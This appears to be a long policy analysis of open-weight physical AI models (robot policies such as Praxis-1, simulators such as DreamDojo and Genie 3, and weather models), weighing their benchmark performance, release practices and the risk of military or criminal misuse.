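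Lack of interest may explain as much as any of these. NVIDIA promotes Cosmos to engineers, and hobbyists had Wan, which produced better-looking people and already had guides and adapters. Mochi 1 was also rare in the NSFW forums, although its developer reported no precautions, so low interest alone can evidently keep this kind of misuse rare.

The effects of training data and lack of interest are hard to separate, since hobbyists may have ignored Cosmos because it was bad at generating people. NVIDIA could help by publishing how the model responds to its red team's prompts with the guardrail switched off. If the output was poor, the training data would be much of the explanation.

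All of this evidence predates Cosmos 3, which may attract different users. NVIDIA reports that it leads the open models on public rankings for turning text into images and images into video, two tasks hobbyists care about. The Hugging Face card for the 64-billion-parameter version lists only two adapters and nine fine-tuned models, so few people seem to have modified that version and shared the result there. More people can afford to run and adapt the smaller versions, so those would be a better place to look for early signs of misuse.

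## DreamDojo and Praxis-1: open models for robots

DreamDojo, which a team from NVIDIA and several universities presented in February 2026, began as a Cosmos model. It simulates a robot, taking a camera image and a series of movement commands and generating a video of what would happen. Praxis-1, whose weights Runway published on 11 November 2026, controls a robot, taking camera images and a task and outputting the movements. With either model, sexual deepfakes are a smaller worry than weapons, since a model useful for warehouse robots could also be useful for weapons.

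### How DreamDojo learned from human video

Robot footage is scarce because someone has to operate a real robot to record it. People can film their own hands far more cheaply, and objects obey the same physics whether a person or a robot moves them. In *DreamDojo*, Gao, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained Cosmos-Predict2.5 further on 44,711 hours of first-person video of people handling things. Nearly all of it came from crowdsourced recordings in homes, shops, factories, schools and offices.

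Unlike a robot's log, which records the commands that moved its arm, a video of someone packing a bag contains none of the commands a simulator needs. A network trained only on such video may learn that mugs often slide but not what makes them slide. The team therefore inferred the missing commands.

It trained a separate network for this, with 700 million parameters in two halves. The first half looks at two consecutive frames and boils down the change between them to 32 numbers, called a latent action. The second half receives the earlier frame and the 32 numbers and has to reconstruct the later frame. Training maximises

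log p(next frame | current frame, a) − β·D

where a is the latent action, D measures how far the first half's output strays from a fixed random distribution, and β is one millionth. The D term discourages the network from packing more into a than it needs.

A frame at this stage has 320 by 240 pixels, or 230,400 colour values, so 32 numbers cannot hold a picture. The second half already receives the earlier frame, which shows the kitchen, the mug and the hand. Only the movement is missing, so the 32 numbers come to represent that. When the team looked up pairs of frames with similar latent actions, it found people and robots making the same movement in very different surroundings.

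The team then used 256 H100 processors to train the simulator, in versions with 2 billion and 14 billion parameters, to predict video from latent actions. Each compressed frame covers four frames of video, and the network receives only the four actions for those frames, since later actions cannot affect them.

The next stage adapts the simulator to one robot. A humanoid's joint commands are very different from latent actions, so the team resets the layer that takes actions as input and trains all the weights on recordings of that robot. The recordings can come from just a few places. The team reports that the adapted simulator can still handle objects and rooms that don't appear in the robot recordings.

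At this point DreamDojo needs 35 rounds of noise removal for each short clip and generates 2.72 frames a second. The last stage trains a faster copy that needs only four rounds. During training, the copy continues from its own earlier output instead of perfect footage, so it learns to handle its own mistakes. It generates 10.81 frames a second on one H100 and can run for over a minute, though its videos match real recordings slightly less well. On a desktop computer with an RTX 5090, a gaming card, the team steered a virtual humanoid in real time with a virtual-reality controller.

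To see how much the human video helped, the team measured how closely generated frames matched real ones in a test with unfamiliar objects. The score, in decibels (higher is better), was 19.95 without human video, 19.92 with the video alone and 20.34 with latent actions added. Using hand positions recorded by a headset raised it to 20.47, so the inferred actions captured about three quarters of the gain from recorded positions. That gain is small, but the full training had an effect that people noticed. Twelve volunteers preferred the physics of the smaller DreamDojo to that of plain Cosmos in 62.5% of comparisons. All these figures come from the developers.

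### From video to movement in Praxis-1

Praxis-1 is a world action model with 27 billion parameters that predicts video and actions together. It builds on the same video pre-training as Runway's closed world models and is a "mixture of experts", which means it uses only some of its parameters for any given input.

To use it, a developer supplies the camera views, the robot's current state and an instruction such as "Pick up the red pepper and place it in the mug". According to Runway, the model then predicts the actions needed to carry out the task. The robot moves, the cameras record the result, and the cycle repeats.

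Runway's *Introducing Praxis-1* (2026) reports a test of whether ordinary web video can replace footage of remotely steered robots. After fine-tuning, models first trained on web video placed objects an average of 16.1 centimetres from the target, compared with 16.0 for those first trained on robot video. The difference is negligible, although an error of 16 centimetres would often miss a plate. If the result holds for larger models, robot footage, which is scarce, matters much less than people in the field assumed, for every developer and every robot task.

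Developers can adapt Praxis-1 to a new machine by retraining all of it or by adding a LoRA. Runway tried this on Google's RT-1 robot, which was not in the training data, and reports 80.0% success on the SimplerEnv benchmark, compared with 52.4% for the robot's original policy (the software that decides how it moves). The weights come with code for running and fine-tuning the model, all under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that allows use for any purpose, including commercial use.

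### Testing a robot without the robot

Testing a new policy on real hardware is slow, and a bad policy can break things. A world model can substitute for the hardware. The policy chooses a movement, the world model generates what the camera would see next, and the policy responds to that.

*Accelerating Robot Policy Evaluation with General World Models* (Chen, Leavitt and colleagues, 2026) reports Runway's test of this idea. The researchers ran eight policies in simulation, from the same starting images as trials that other people had already done on a real robot arm. About ten people rated each of the 1,450 simulated attempts for how far the robot got with its task. The policies' average simulated scores correlated with their real-world scores at 0.95. A correlation of 1 would mean that the eight pairs of scores, plotted as points, lie on a rising straight line.

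That is a good result, but the correlation is based on eight policies, not the 16,000 ratings. If the eight were a random sample, a standard calculation would put the true correlation between about 0.74 and 0.99. The simulator identified the best and worst policies, and it mixed up the order of only those that performed about equally well.

A high correlation also does not mean that the simulated success rates are accurate. Suppose three policies succeed in 20%, 40% and 60% of real attempts, and in 60%, 70% and 80% of simulated ones. The correlation is perfect, but the worst policy's simulated success rate is three times its real one. Chen and colleagues state that they tested the ranking of policies, not their absolute success rates.

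Runway cites the 0.95 figure in its September announcement of Praxis-1, but measured it in GWM-Robotics, a closed model that outsiders have to request access to. The figure is therefore evidence that world models are useful, but not evidence for publishing their weights.

DreamDojo is a better example for that purpose. Gao and colleagues trained a policy to pack fruit into a bag, saved it at different points in its training, and tried the saved versions in 20 scenes, both on a real robot and in DreamDojo. The correlation between the real and simulated results was 0.995. The test covered only one task on one type of robot, and half-trained and fully trained versions of a policy are presumably easier to tell apart than eight finished ones.

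The same team used DreamDojo to help a robot choose its next move. Five versions of the policy each proposed a movement, DreamDojo predicted the outcomes, and another network picked the most promising movement. In one group of policies, this raised the success rate by 17% over the best single version. It nearly doubled the rate compared with picking a proposal at random.

*WorldEval* (2025) suggests using simulation to catch a new policy's dangerous movements before they happen on a real machine. DreamDojo's weakness for this purpose is that it is poor at generating subtle failures, so its simulated success rates were often higher than the real ones. Jeon, Ye and colleagues point out in *Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation via Autoregressive Video World Models* that errors also build up over long simulations. For now, a team can reasonably use such a simulator to choose which policies to try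 on hardware, but not to replace the hardware tests.

### What a 46% success rate means

Runway's main evidence for Praxis-1 is the model's score on RoboLab-120, a benchmark from NVIDIA. *RoboLab* (Yang, Dagli and colleagues, 2026) describes 120 pick-and-place tasks that a simulated robot arm carries out at a table with household objects. Some require moving only one object, while others involve counting, stacking or turning things over. An attempt counts as a success if everything ends up in the right place, even if the robot picked up the wrong item on the way.

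General-purpose models can control robots too, by processing camera images, reasoning in words and then outputting a movement. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots*, trained an open-weight model, Qwen3.8-27B, to do this. They report that systems built on OpenAI's closed GPT-6 Astra have outperformed the best earlier policies on RoboLab. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026), which tested Astra on twelve benchmarks including RoboLab, calls its success on RoboLab moderate. The table below includes Qwen and π0.5, a vision-language-action model. NVIDIA defines this type of model as a robot policy adapted from a model that had learned to describe images in words.

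| System | Success on RoboLab-120 | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Praxis-1 | 46.2% | Runway |
| FLUX 3 Action | 42.9% | Runway |
| Qwen3.8-27B, trained on robot tasks | 37.3% | Tang and colleagues |
| Cosmos 3 Nano | 36.8% | Runway |
| π0.5 | 28.0% | Yang and colleagues |
| Qwen3.8-27B, before that training | 5.4% | Tang and colleagues |

The figure for Praxis-1 comes from its developer and is based on 1,200 attempts. If the attempts were independent, the margin of error would be about three percentage points either way, so Praxis-1's lead over FLUX 3 Action could be due to chance, but its lead over Cosmos 3 Nano is too large for chance to explain.

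Praxis-1 therefore fails more often than it succeeds at tasks like putting a pepper in a mug. This offers some protection against misuse in which the robot gets only one attempt. If a crime required three such steps in a row, each with a 46.2% chance of success, the whole sequence would succeed about one time in ten (0.462³ ≈ 0.10).

The low success rate is less reassuring when the user can tolerate failures. With three tries at a single step, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.538³, or about 84%. This assumes that the tries are independent, and is probably too high, because the 46.2% is an average over tasks and the model may fail at some of them every time. But a group that can send ten cheap machines does not need every one to work, and may not care what the failed ones hit. A warehouse operator, by contrast, can't use a robot that drops every second parcel. Low reliability may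 therefore reduce the benefits of a robot model more than it reduces the harm.

Fine-tuning can also lower the failure rate. RoboLab tests policies on tasks and scenes they have not practised. Policies fine-tuned for one robot and a few tasks usually do much better, as Runway's 80.0% on the RT-1 robot suggests, and anyone planning to misuse a model would fine-tune it for the job.

### Military and criminal use

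The fine-tuning that prepares Praxis-1 for a warehouse arm could also prepare it for a machine that carries ammunition or places explosives. Someone who wants to misuse Cosmos has to switch off a guardrail. Runway's announcement of the Praxis-1 weights mentions no such filter, and it is hard to see what one would check. It could reject instructions that contain violent words, but a user can fine-tune the model on a violent movement and label it "task 7". Checking the output would also be hard, because a list of movements doesn't depict anything the way a picture does. A program that watches the cameras and stops the robot near people would be more useful than a filter, but just as easy to remove.

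DreamDojo has a different military use. A laboratory could rehearse a robot's mission in simulated buildings before risking the machine. The model is better suited to handling objects than to fighting. Gao and colleagues concede that it is bad at simulating uncommon movements such as slapping and fast waving.

The models might be used in these ways, but nothing in the published accounts of either one shows that anyone has done so. In one concrete military case from the debate over open weights, Chinese researchers allegedly built a tool on Meta's Llama, which is a language model. NTIA's list of military uses covered only those that rival states might explore. Neither the Llama case nor the list is evidence about robot models. The uses Runway documents are all civilian.

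A lack of reported misuse would not prove much. 404 Media found pornography made with Wan within a day because hobbyists post their videos, and a deepfake is itself evidence of misuse. But a robot's movements do not show which model produced them. Armies have good reason to keep their software secret, and Runway cannot see what happens on computers it does not own. Praxis-1's weights had been public for only weeks when Tang and colleagues finished their paper in late November 2026.

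Fears about drones need particular care because the results for DreamDojo and Praxis-1 come from arms, humanoids and robots on wheeled bases, and provide little evidence about flight. Praxis-1 can run on a Jetson Thor, a computer that fits inside a robot, but a small drone might have to rely on a radio link to a larger machine, and an opponent could jam that link. An army that wants a drone to follow a truck also doesn't need a model that can handle objects.

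Not everyone would regard military use as misuse. Runway argues that "securing ourselves and our allies" will rely on American leadership in physical AI, which suggests it sees some defence uses as a benefit. But a developer that publishes a model's weights can't restrict them to allies.

### Hardware, data and skill

Published weights spare other developers the most expensive stage of training. The 256 H100s used to pre-train DreamDojo would cost $6.4 million to buy at the early-2025 price of about $25,000 each, though a developer could rent them for less. Adapting DreamDojo to a robot took another 128 H100s by default. That is probably more than necessary, since AIBuildAI retrained a Cosmos model as large as the smaller DreamDojo with only eight A100s.

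Small world models need even less computing power. An Oxford team ran all the experiments in *OnlyAct* on single graphics cards with 24 gigabytes of memory, and training each world model took about five hours. These models are far less capable than DreamDojo, but the cost of adaptation won't stop a determined group.

Data is a bigger obstacle. Somebody usually has to steer the robot through a task many times to produce examples, and a criminal group would struggle to outsource this work. The team that tested GPT-6 Astra on eight real robot set-ups found such demonstrations expensive to collect.

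Tang and colleagues used no demonstrations. Their model practised in a simulator that reported only whether each attempt had succeeded, and training made the movements and reasoning from successful attempts more likely. They then connected the model to a real two-armed robot that it had never encountered in training. The model succeeded in 18 of 30 trials of lining up blocks or lifting an object by ten centimetres, whereas the same model before training succeeded in none. The trials were few and easy, but the method replaces demonstrations with computing time and needs no world model.

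Skill matters less than it did, because open releases are partly meant to reduce the skill required. Praxis-1 works with LeRobot, a popular robotics toolkit from Hugging Face, and comes with tutorials for fine-tuning. A competent robotics student could probably adapt it, but might not be able to make a machine work outdoors in the rain while people try to stop it.

The need for physical robots may be the most durable barrier to misuse. A person with one graphics card can make a thousand deepfakes and send them anywhere, but a thousand robots are expensive and must be delivered, and the police can seize them and trace who bought them. This limits criminals using Praxis-1 much more than armies, which buy machines in bulk.

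Given these barriers, open weights would probably most help an armed group or a small state with good engineers, some machines and no budget for a cluster. A large state can pay for its own pre-training, and a burglar has cheaper methods than a robot that fails half the time. The number of such groups that want a robot that manipulates objects, rather than one that flies into something, matters more than any benchmark result, and estimating it is a job for military analysts.

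The marginal risk of Praxis-1 looks small at present. Cosmos 3 Nano was already public, with a score about nine points lower, and Tang and colleagues reached a similar level from an open language model within two weeks of Runway's release. GPT-6 Astra is a closed alternative, although OpenAI can watch for misuse of it, and in tests on twelve benchmarks, it needed far too much time and money for commercial use even on simple tasks. But the success rate of open robot models rose by about nine points from π0.5 to Cosmos 3 Nano, and by about nine more from there to Praxis-1. Neither step is alarming by itself, but together they raised the rate from 28% to 46%.

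### How researchers judge their own releases

Runway wrote in September that it was testing Praxis-1 with partners to ensure "both efficacy and safety" and to close gaps before general release. As in a staged release, selected partners got the model first and the public got it about six weeks later. The partners were robot companies trying the model on their own machines, which is a good test of how well it handles tasks but reveals little about who might abuse it. The November announcement gives success rates but no safety results. DreamDojo discusses only technical shortcomings in its limitations section.

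Academic teams that submit to NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, must answer a checklist question about safeguards for models with a high risk of misuse. *OnlyAct* answered "not applicable", citing the comparison with AdaWorld and adding that its models "are not general-purpose photorealistic generators".

This answer is convincing for deepfakes, because a model that cannot produce a lifelike person is not much use for humiliating someone. But a simulator can be useful for training robots without being photorealistic, so the answer doesn't apply to them.

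The comparison with AdaWorld is also a problem, because the paper's main claim is that its method transfers actions from a demonstration video to new scenes markedly better than earlier methods, including AdaWorld's. If that ability has harmful uses, the new model should be somewhat better at those too. The team may still be right that the risk is low, since its model generates video and does not move anything. But that argument would rest on what the model can do, like the *RoboAlign-R1* team's, and not on the comparison with AdaWorld.

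The conference's guidelines also define "not applicable" to mean that the paper poses no such risks, which is a stronger claim than that it poses no more risk than the last model. Elsewhere on the same form, the *OnlyAct* team lists misuse among the challenges that its paper discusses. The form is partly to blame, because its examples of risky releases are language models, image generators and datasets scraped from the web, which do little to prompt a team with a robot model to think about physical harm.

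## Genie 3: a simulator kept closed, and its open counterparts

Runway let partners try Praxis-1 for about six weeks and then published its weights. Google DeepMind has gradually widened access to Genie 3, its interactive simulator, but has not published its weights. Other developers have since published models that do a similar job, so we can estimate how long withholding Genie 3's weights kept this ability scarce and what Google gained from it.

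### What Genie 3 generates

Genie 3 turns a typed description, such as a canyon in Iceland with a river at the bottom, into a scene that the user can move through. According to the announcement, *Genie 3* (Parker-Holder and Fruchter, 5 August 2025), the model runs at 24 frames a second in 720p, or about 42 milliseconds per frame.

A generator like Wan works on a whole clip at once and can adjust the first second to suit the last, but Genie 3 has to finish each frame before the user presses the next key. Each frame also has to fit what came before, so a user who walks away from a temple and returns a minute later should find the same temple with the same trees beside it. DeepMind described Genie 3's scenes as largely consistent for several minutes, with a visual memory of up to one minute. Users could also type an instruction to change the weather or add a character.

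The first version offered few direct actions, had trouble simulating interactions between several independent characters, and could not reproduce real places accurately.

DeepMind also wanted to use Genie 3 to train software agents. It gave its game-playing agent SIMA a goal in each generated world, and SIMA pursued the goal by sending movement commands. Genie 3 did not receive the goal and only predicted the result of each command. Parker-Holder and Fruchter also expect such worlds to help expose agents' weaknesses, a use that safety researchers outside Google would presumably value as much as those inside.

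### From a few testers to paying subscribers

At first DeepMind gave access only to a small group of academics and creators. Parker-Holder and Fruchter say that the model's "open-ended and real-time capabilities" raise new safety challenges, and that a limited preview would let DeepMind collect feedback and learn about risks and how to reduce them. They don't name a particular risk, but one plausible difficulty is that a service has to check a live world while the user is already in it, whereas it can check a finished clip before anyone sees it.

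Google's *Project Genie* announced a web application that opened on 29 January 2026 to adult AI Ultra subscribers in the United States. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind opens Project Genie to US Gemini subscribers* notes that sessions lasted only 60 seconds and that the typed events shown in August were missing. Bellan (2026), in *I built marshmallow castles in Google’s new AI world generator*, described the wider access as part of a push for user feedback. If the news aggregator Particle.news is right in *Google Launches Project Genie, an Experimental Tool for AI-Built Interactive Worlds*, sessions were short because each one occupied a dedicated chip and Google wanted more people to get a turn.

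In May, Google extended Project Genie to adult Ultra subscribers worldwide and let them start from real places in Street View, initially in the United States, as Engadget's *Project Genie adds Google Street View integration* reports. Google (2026) lists Project Genie under the $200 Ultra plan but not the $100 one.

*Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026) announced the next model on 27 October, with sound, more natural human movement and better physics. As with Genie 3, Google gave it first to a few trusted testers and then to eligible Ultra subscribers, but this time it moved faster, opening access to subscribers within weeks (Google, *Genie 4 is now available*). The same update lengthened Genie 3 sessions to three minutes and added the missing typed events.

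### What hosting allows

Project Genie users must be at least 18, sign in with a personal Google account and have a paid subscription, according to Google's *Get started with Project Genie*. A payment card proves little about age, but an investigator could use it to start tracing a user.

Google screens all user inputs and model outputs, and marks all video and audio with its SynthID watermark. Particle.news' *Google DeepMind Rolls Out Project Genie to AI Ultra Subscribers* reports that the filters block explicit content and recognisable copyrighted material, and that journalists saw Disney-like results disappear. Some of these controls therefore protect film studios and Google's legal position as well as the public.

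Hosting also lets a company hold back part of a model or withdraw it later. DeepMind demonstrated typed events in August 2025, left them out of the January prototype and added them once Genie 4 was ready. Nothing indicates that safety was the reason for the delay. But if the feature had caused problems, Google could have removed it for every user on the same day, which Alibaba could not have done with Wan.

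Outsiders mostly have to trust Google about how well these controls work. NewsBricks' *Google DeepMind Unveils Genie 4 With Interactive Simulations* mentions internal safety evaluations, but nobody outside Google can repeat them on the unfiltered model.

### The open counterparts

The closest open equivalent of Genie 3 is LingBot-World, which Ant Group's robotics company Robbyant published in January 2026. Its technical report, *Advancing Open-source World Models*, presents the release as a way to narrow the gap between open and closed technology.

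Robbyant started from the 14-billion-parameter version of Wan 2.2. It lengthened the training clips step by step, from 5 seconds to 60, so that the network learned to keep a scene stable. The result has two halves of about 14 billion parameters each, one for the overall layout and one for fine detail. This model processes all frames of a clip together, so it is too slow for live use. Robbyant therefore trained a faster copy that looks only at earlier frames and needs few rounds of noise removal. *Advancing Open-source World Models* reports that the copy's videos often looked worse than the original's. The team added further training to reduce drift, but the best pictures and the highest speed may still come from different networks.

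| System | Date | Picture | Speed | Duration | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genie 3 (Google DeepMind) | Shown August 2025, US subscribers January 2026 | 720p | Live, 24 frames a second | A few minutes; public sessions of 1 minute, later 3 | Hosted, paid |
| Matrix-Game 2.0 (Skywork) | By January 2026 | 480p | Live | "Short" | Open |
| HY-World 1.5 (Tencent) | By January 2026 | 720p | Live | "Medium" | Open |
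| LingBot-World (Ant Group) | January 2026 | 720p | Live, 16 frames a second | About a minute | Weights and code public |
| LingBot-World 2.0 (Ant Group) | July 2026 | 720p | Live, 60 frames a second | No limit, according to its developer | Weights public |
| PAN 2 (MBZUAI) | November 2026 | 704 by 1248 | Finished clips | Up to 20 seconds | Weights and code public, Apache 2.0 |

The words "short" and "medium" are Robbyant's ratings of its competitors. It rated both Genie 3 and its own model "long".

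Skywork has also continued its Matrix-Game series. *Matrix-Game 3.0* (2026) describes a 5-billion-parameter model that runs live at 720p, and *Matrix-Game 3.5* (2026) reports live sessions of about a minute. LingBot-World is still the better basis for dating the open models, because its report gives figures close to Genie 3's and links to the files.

PAN 2, the newest of the group, is a different kind of system. The Institute of Foundation Models at MBZUAI, a university in Abu Dhabi, released it on 10 November. According to gen-ai.news' *MBZUAI’s IFM Releases PAN 2, an Open 29B World Model* (2026), a language model plans the events and a 29-billion-parameter video model renders them. The user supplies a scene and a written action, then waits for a clip. The institute also has an interactive model, PAN Arcadia, which The Deep View describes as a research preview.

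*PAN 2* (Xing, 2026) reports a test in which the model had to simulate plans of several steps. It got 75.1% of the steps right and completed 34.0% of the plans. If each plan had four independent steps and one wrong step ruined it, 75.1% accuracy per step would complete about 32% of plans (0.751⁴), close to the reported 34.0%. Raising accuracy per step to 90% would complete about 66%. So a simulator that is only somewhat more accurate at each step may be far more useful for planning.

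The Korean PyTorch community's *MBZUAI, LLM이 행동 시간표를 쓰고 29B 확산 모델이 영상으로 옮기는 오픈 월드* (2026) reports that PAN 2 came first of six models on full plans, but its lead of 1.5 percentage points is smaller than the variation between repeated runs. MiniMax H3 beat it on single actions and in human ratings. The published weights cover only the video model, so users have to choose a language model to write the plan. The public training code lacks two stages, one of which averages the weights of several trained versions. Generating a 20-second clip requires a GPU with about 141 gigabytes of memory, although slower setups work with 48.

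For someone who only wants to explore a generated world, Google's subscription is cheaper than buying hardware to run an open model. At $200 a month, ten years of subscription would cost $24,000, about the price of a single H100 processor in early 2025.

### Where the figures mislead

In these announcements, "duration" can mean how long a session may last, how long the picture stays coherent, or how far back the model remembers. The Indian Express' *What is Genie 4, Google's new world model* reports that Genie 4 keeps a scene consistent for up to two minutes, double its predecessor's limit, but DeepMind had claimed several minutes for Genie 3. The doubling probably refers to Genie 3's one-minute memory or its old one-minute session limit. Google recommends Genie 3 over Genie 4 for longer runs.

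LingBot-World 2.0 has the same problem. *Infinite Worlds with Versatile Interactions* (2026) claims an "unbounded interaction horizon" with steady picture quality, but a world can keep its picture quality indefinitely and still show a different house on the same corner each time the player returns.

*WorldRoamBench* (Xu, Sui and colleagues, 2026) compared ten open interactive models with two closed ones, Genie 3 and Alibaba's Happy Oyster, on more than 1,000 cases lasting 10 to 60 seconds. In each case, every model gets the same starting picture and sequence of key presses. Software then works out from the video how the camera moved and checks that against the keys, four frames at a time. This catches a model that ignores a command and overcompensates later, which a comparison of whole routes can miss.

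For picture quality, the team scores every three-second stretch of video and calculates

drift = (best stretch − worst stretch) ÷ best stretch

In a made-up example, if the best stretch scores 0.80 and the worst 0.60, drift is 25%, even if the picture recovers by the end. To test memory, the model generates a trip out and back, and software builds a three-dimensional reconstruction from each half and checks whether the two match.

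No model did well on everything, and even the best reached only moderate scores. Memory deteriorated most as videos got longer, and models often let the user walk through solid obstacles. Open models lagged behind on mechanics, such as collisions and falls. The project's leaders work in an Alibaba laboratory, and Alibaba makes one of the two closed models, so an independent replication would be useful.

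### A delay of about half a year

LingBot-World, an open equivalent of Genie 3 by the headline figures, appeared between five and six months later. It matched Genie 3's resolution, ran in real time at two thirds of Genie 3's frame rate, and kept a scene consistent for about a minute.

The general public got access to Genie 3 and an open counterpart at almost the same time. Google admitted its first paying customers in the same month that Robbyant published LingBot-World. Starling Lab (2026), a Stanford group, wrote on 2 February that making a navigable world from a flat picture was "now a commodity", and cited Tencent's open model as an alternative for people with a professional-grade computer.

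The gap in physical behaviour lasted longer. A June 2026 paper by Xu and colleagues found that open models were still behind on mechanics ten months after DeepMind's announcement. One of the two closed models in the paper isn't Google's, so the result describes closed models as a group and may overstate or understate Genie 3's own lead. It is too early to tell how long any gap with Genie 4 will last. PAN 2 came out two weeks after Genie 4 but doesn't respond in real time.

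The delay was short partly because Alibaba had already published Wan 2.2, so Robbyant did not have to train a video model from scratch. DeepMind also helped unintentionally, by showing that the method worked even though it kept Genie 3's weights secret. Robbyant's report cites Genie 3 as evidence that an interactive model benefits from starting with a strong video generator.

Keeping Genie 3 closed therefore delayed open counterparts by half a year, while Alibaba was publishing their main ingredient. The delay might have been longer if Alibaba had also held back. Le Fil IA's *L'IFM de MBZUAI publie PAN 2, un modèle de monde ouvert* (2026) reports that even MBZUAI, which trained PAN 2's main video network from scratch, took the decoder, which turns compressed video back into pixels, from Alibaba's Wan 2.2.

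### Companies that do both

Google does not object to open weights in general. The website on which Hadsell and colleagues presented Genie 4 also promotes Gemma, a family of open models. In the 2025 announcement, DeepMind gave safety reasons for limiting access to the service, which is a separate decision from withholding the weights. The later documents also mention a subscription price, a shortage of chips and a wish for feedback. All of this is consistent with a sincere concern about safety, but also with a company that has an expensive product to sell. A contract allowing outside researchers to examine the weights, as in the tiered schemes that Özcan and colleagues propose, would support the safety explanation. Google's announcements offer testers and partners only the use of the model.

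Runway's argument for opening Praxis-1 is that robot makers need to run and adapt it themselves. That doesn't apply to GWM Worlds 2, its interactive world model, which people can use over the internet, but it does apply to GWM-Robotics, its closed simulator for testing robot policies. So Runway's published reasons explain why it opened Praxis-1 better than why it kept other models closed. These reasons are commercial and practical, and none implies that the closed models are more dangerous.

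Alibaba published the weights of Wan 2.1 and 2.2, while Xu and colleagues, some of whom work there, class Happy Oyster as closed. They also mention a Wan 2.7, but it is less certain whether Alibaba still publishes Wan's weights. LingBot-World and ABot-World-0 both build on Wan 2.2, and Astra builds on 2.1. This could mean that Alibaba stopped publishing after 2.2, or only that developers need months to build on any model. When Alibaba released Wan 2.1, it pointed to the number of derivatives people had made of its language models. A company that publishes weights to win users may stop once it has them, even without a safety concern. Without a statement from Alibaba, this is one possibility among several.

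MBZUAI gives the plainest explanation for publishing a model. Hector Liu, who directs its institute's Silicon Valley laboratory, told the Emirati news agency WAM that PAN 2 was published to let researchers test it, understand its limits and build on it (*MBZUAI launches open-source PAN 2 model to simulate physical events*, 2026). This is the research case for openness, and it has little to do with whether the model could do harm.

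### What Google gained, and what researchers lost

Google's half-year would have been most valuable if somebody had used it to prepare for open models. SynthID identifies video from Google's own systems, so it doesn't help a newspaper recognise a scene made with LingBot-World, whose users can leave out any watermark. DeepMind may have learned a good deal from its testers about how people misuse live worlds, but those lessons will help other developers only if DeepMind publishes them.

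Google's control over Genie itself is a more solid gain, and it matters more with each version. Starling Lab points out that Genie 3 continues a photograph beyond its edges and invents places the camera never saw. Someone could start from a news photograph and "film" what supposedly lay around the corner. Genie 4 adds people who move naturally and hold conversations, and users can insert a new person while the scene is running. If Google published those weights, impersonating a real person in a live scene might become much easier, and nobody could reverse the decision. The argument that a comparable model is already public is fairly strong for Genie 3 but much weaker for Genie 4.

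Researchers outside Google can still measure much of Genie 3's behavior, as Xu and colleagues did. But they cannot inspect the network to find out why a user passes through a wall, or retrain it on footage from their own robot. They have been able to do both with LingBot-World since January 2026, so what they lose without Genie 3's weights is the difference in quality between the two models. In WorldRoamBench's results, open models trail on collisions and falls, where errors matter most to a robotics team.

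## Open weather models: physical prediction without pictures

Google DeepMind keeps Genie's weights on its own servers, but in August 2026 it published the weights of the models it uses to forecast hurricanes. Its *WeatherNext* (2026) explains that weather affects everyone and that local forecasters should have the tool. Other developers had been publishing weather models since early 2023. Weather models are large simulators of a physical system, but they output temperatures, winds and pressures, so nobody can use them to make sexual deepfakes. They therefore help show whether publishing a physical simulator is risky apart from any images it might generate.

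### From one state of the atmosphere to the next

A weather model works on a grid of points covering the globe. Huawei's Pangu-Weather uses 721 rows and 1,440 columns at 13 heights, according to UCAR, a US university consortium that has connected the model to its own software. One variable, such as temperature, therefore takes about 13.5 million numbers (721 × 1,440 × 13). The numbers for all the variables together make up the state, X.

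Suppose it is noon on Monday. The software gives the network the current state, and the network returns the state six hours later:

X(18:00) = f(X(12:00); θ)

where f is the network and θ stands for its weights. At a point west of Ireland, the pressure might fall from 1,004 to 999 hectopascals (invented figures) because a storm is approaching. The network updates every other point at the same time. The software then feeds in the predicted state for 18:00 and gets the one for midnight. Forty such steps lead to noon on Thursday of the following week, ten days ahead.

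During training, the network learns to predict each recorded state from the one before it (Lang and Magnusson, 2025, *AIFS ENS becomes operational*). In use, it bases each new prediction on its previous ones, so errors carry over as they do in video models.

GenCast, from Google DeepMind, uses the two most recent weather states to predict the next, moving forward twelve hours at a time. Like Wan, it starts from random noise and removes it in stages, so each run gives a slightly different forecast. Google describes a standard set of 50 runs. If 15 of them show hurricane-force winds at a port, forecasters can put the probability at about 30%.

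The weights are no use without a starting state, which is still produced mostly by conventional software. At the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), this software combines the previous short-range forecast with about 60 million observations from satellites, aircraft, ships and buoys. AIFS, the learned model that the centre runs daily, starts from the same state as its physics-based model (ECMWF, 2025). ECMWF also publishes starting states, so anyone can download both the model and the data describing today's atmosphere.

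### Licences that became looser

Huawei's *198808xc/Pangu-Weather* (2023) provided trained models, basic code for running them and an outline of the program. Huawei Cloud's *Pangu Weather* forbids commercial use. Google and Microsoft began with the same licence, Creative Commons BY-NC-SA 4.0, which lets people copy and change the weights for non-commercial purposes, as long as they share any changed versions on the same terms. Both later allowed commercial use.

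| Model | Date | Original terms for the weights | Later change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu-Weather (Huawei) | February 2023 | Non-commercial | None known |
| GraphCast (Google DeepMind) | November 2023 | Non-commercial | Any use, with attribution |
| Aurora (Microsoft) | By November 2024 | Non-commercial | MIT licence, any use |
| GenCast (Google DeepMind) | December 2024 | Non-commercial | Any use, with attribution |
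| AIFS (ECMWF) | December 2024 | Any use, with attribution | None known |
| Earth-2 Medium Range and Nowcasting (NVIDIA) | January 2026 | NVIDIA Open Model License and Apache 2.0 | None known |
| WeatherNext 2 and WeatherNext Cyclones (Google DeepMind) | August 2026 | Any use, with attribution | None known |

Microsoft changed the licence for Aurora's weights between July 2025, when it still described them as non-commercial, and January 2026, when its *Aurora* page listed the MIT licence.

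GenCast's license terms are less clear. Google licenses the code of its open weather models under Apache 2.0 and everything else under Creative Commons BY 4.0, which allows commercial use. But the card for *GenCast Distillation*, a faster model that imitates GenCast, describes GenCast's original weights as non-commercial. The card probably repeats the old terms, so Google's own page is the better source.

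ECMWF allowed any use of its AIFS weights from the start (Santa Cruz, Mertes and colleagues, 2024, *First AIFS model weights are now open*). It also publishes Anemoi, the software framework it developed with national weather services across Europe to train such models. NVIDIA lists weights, data, training recipe and evaluations for Earth-2. In January 2026 it announced a 15-day global model and a model for local storms over the next six hours, and promised a third that would produce the starting states for forecasts (NVIDIA, 2026).

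The non-commercial licences restricted business use rather than dangerous use. Pangu-Weather's licence barred a private forecaster from using the model to sell predictions to wind farms, but arguably allowed a navy to use it to plan an operation, because that use is not commercial.

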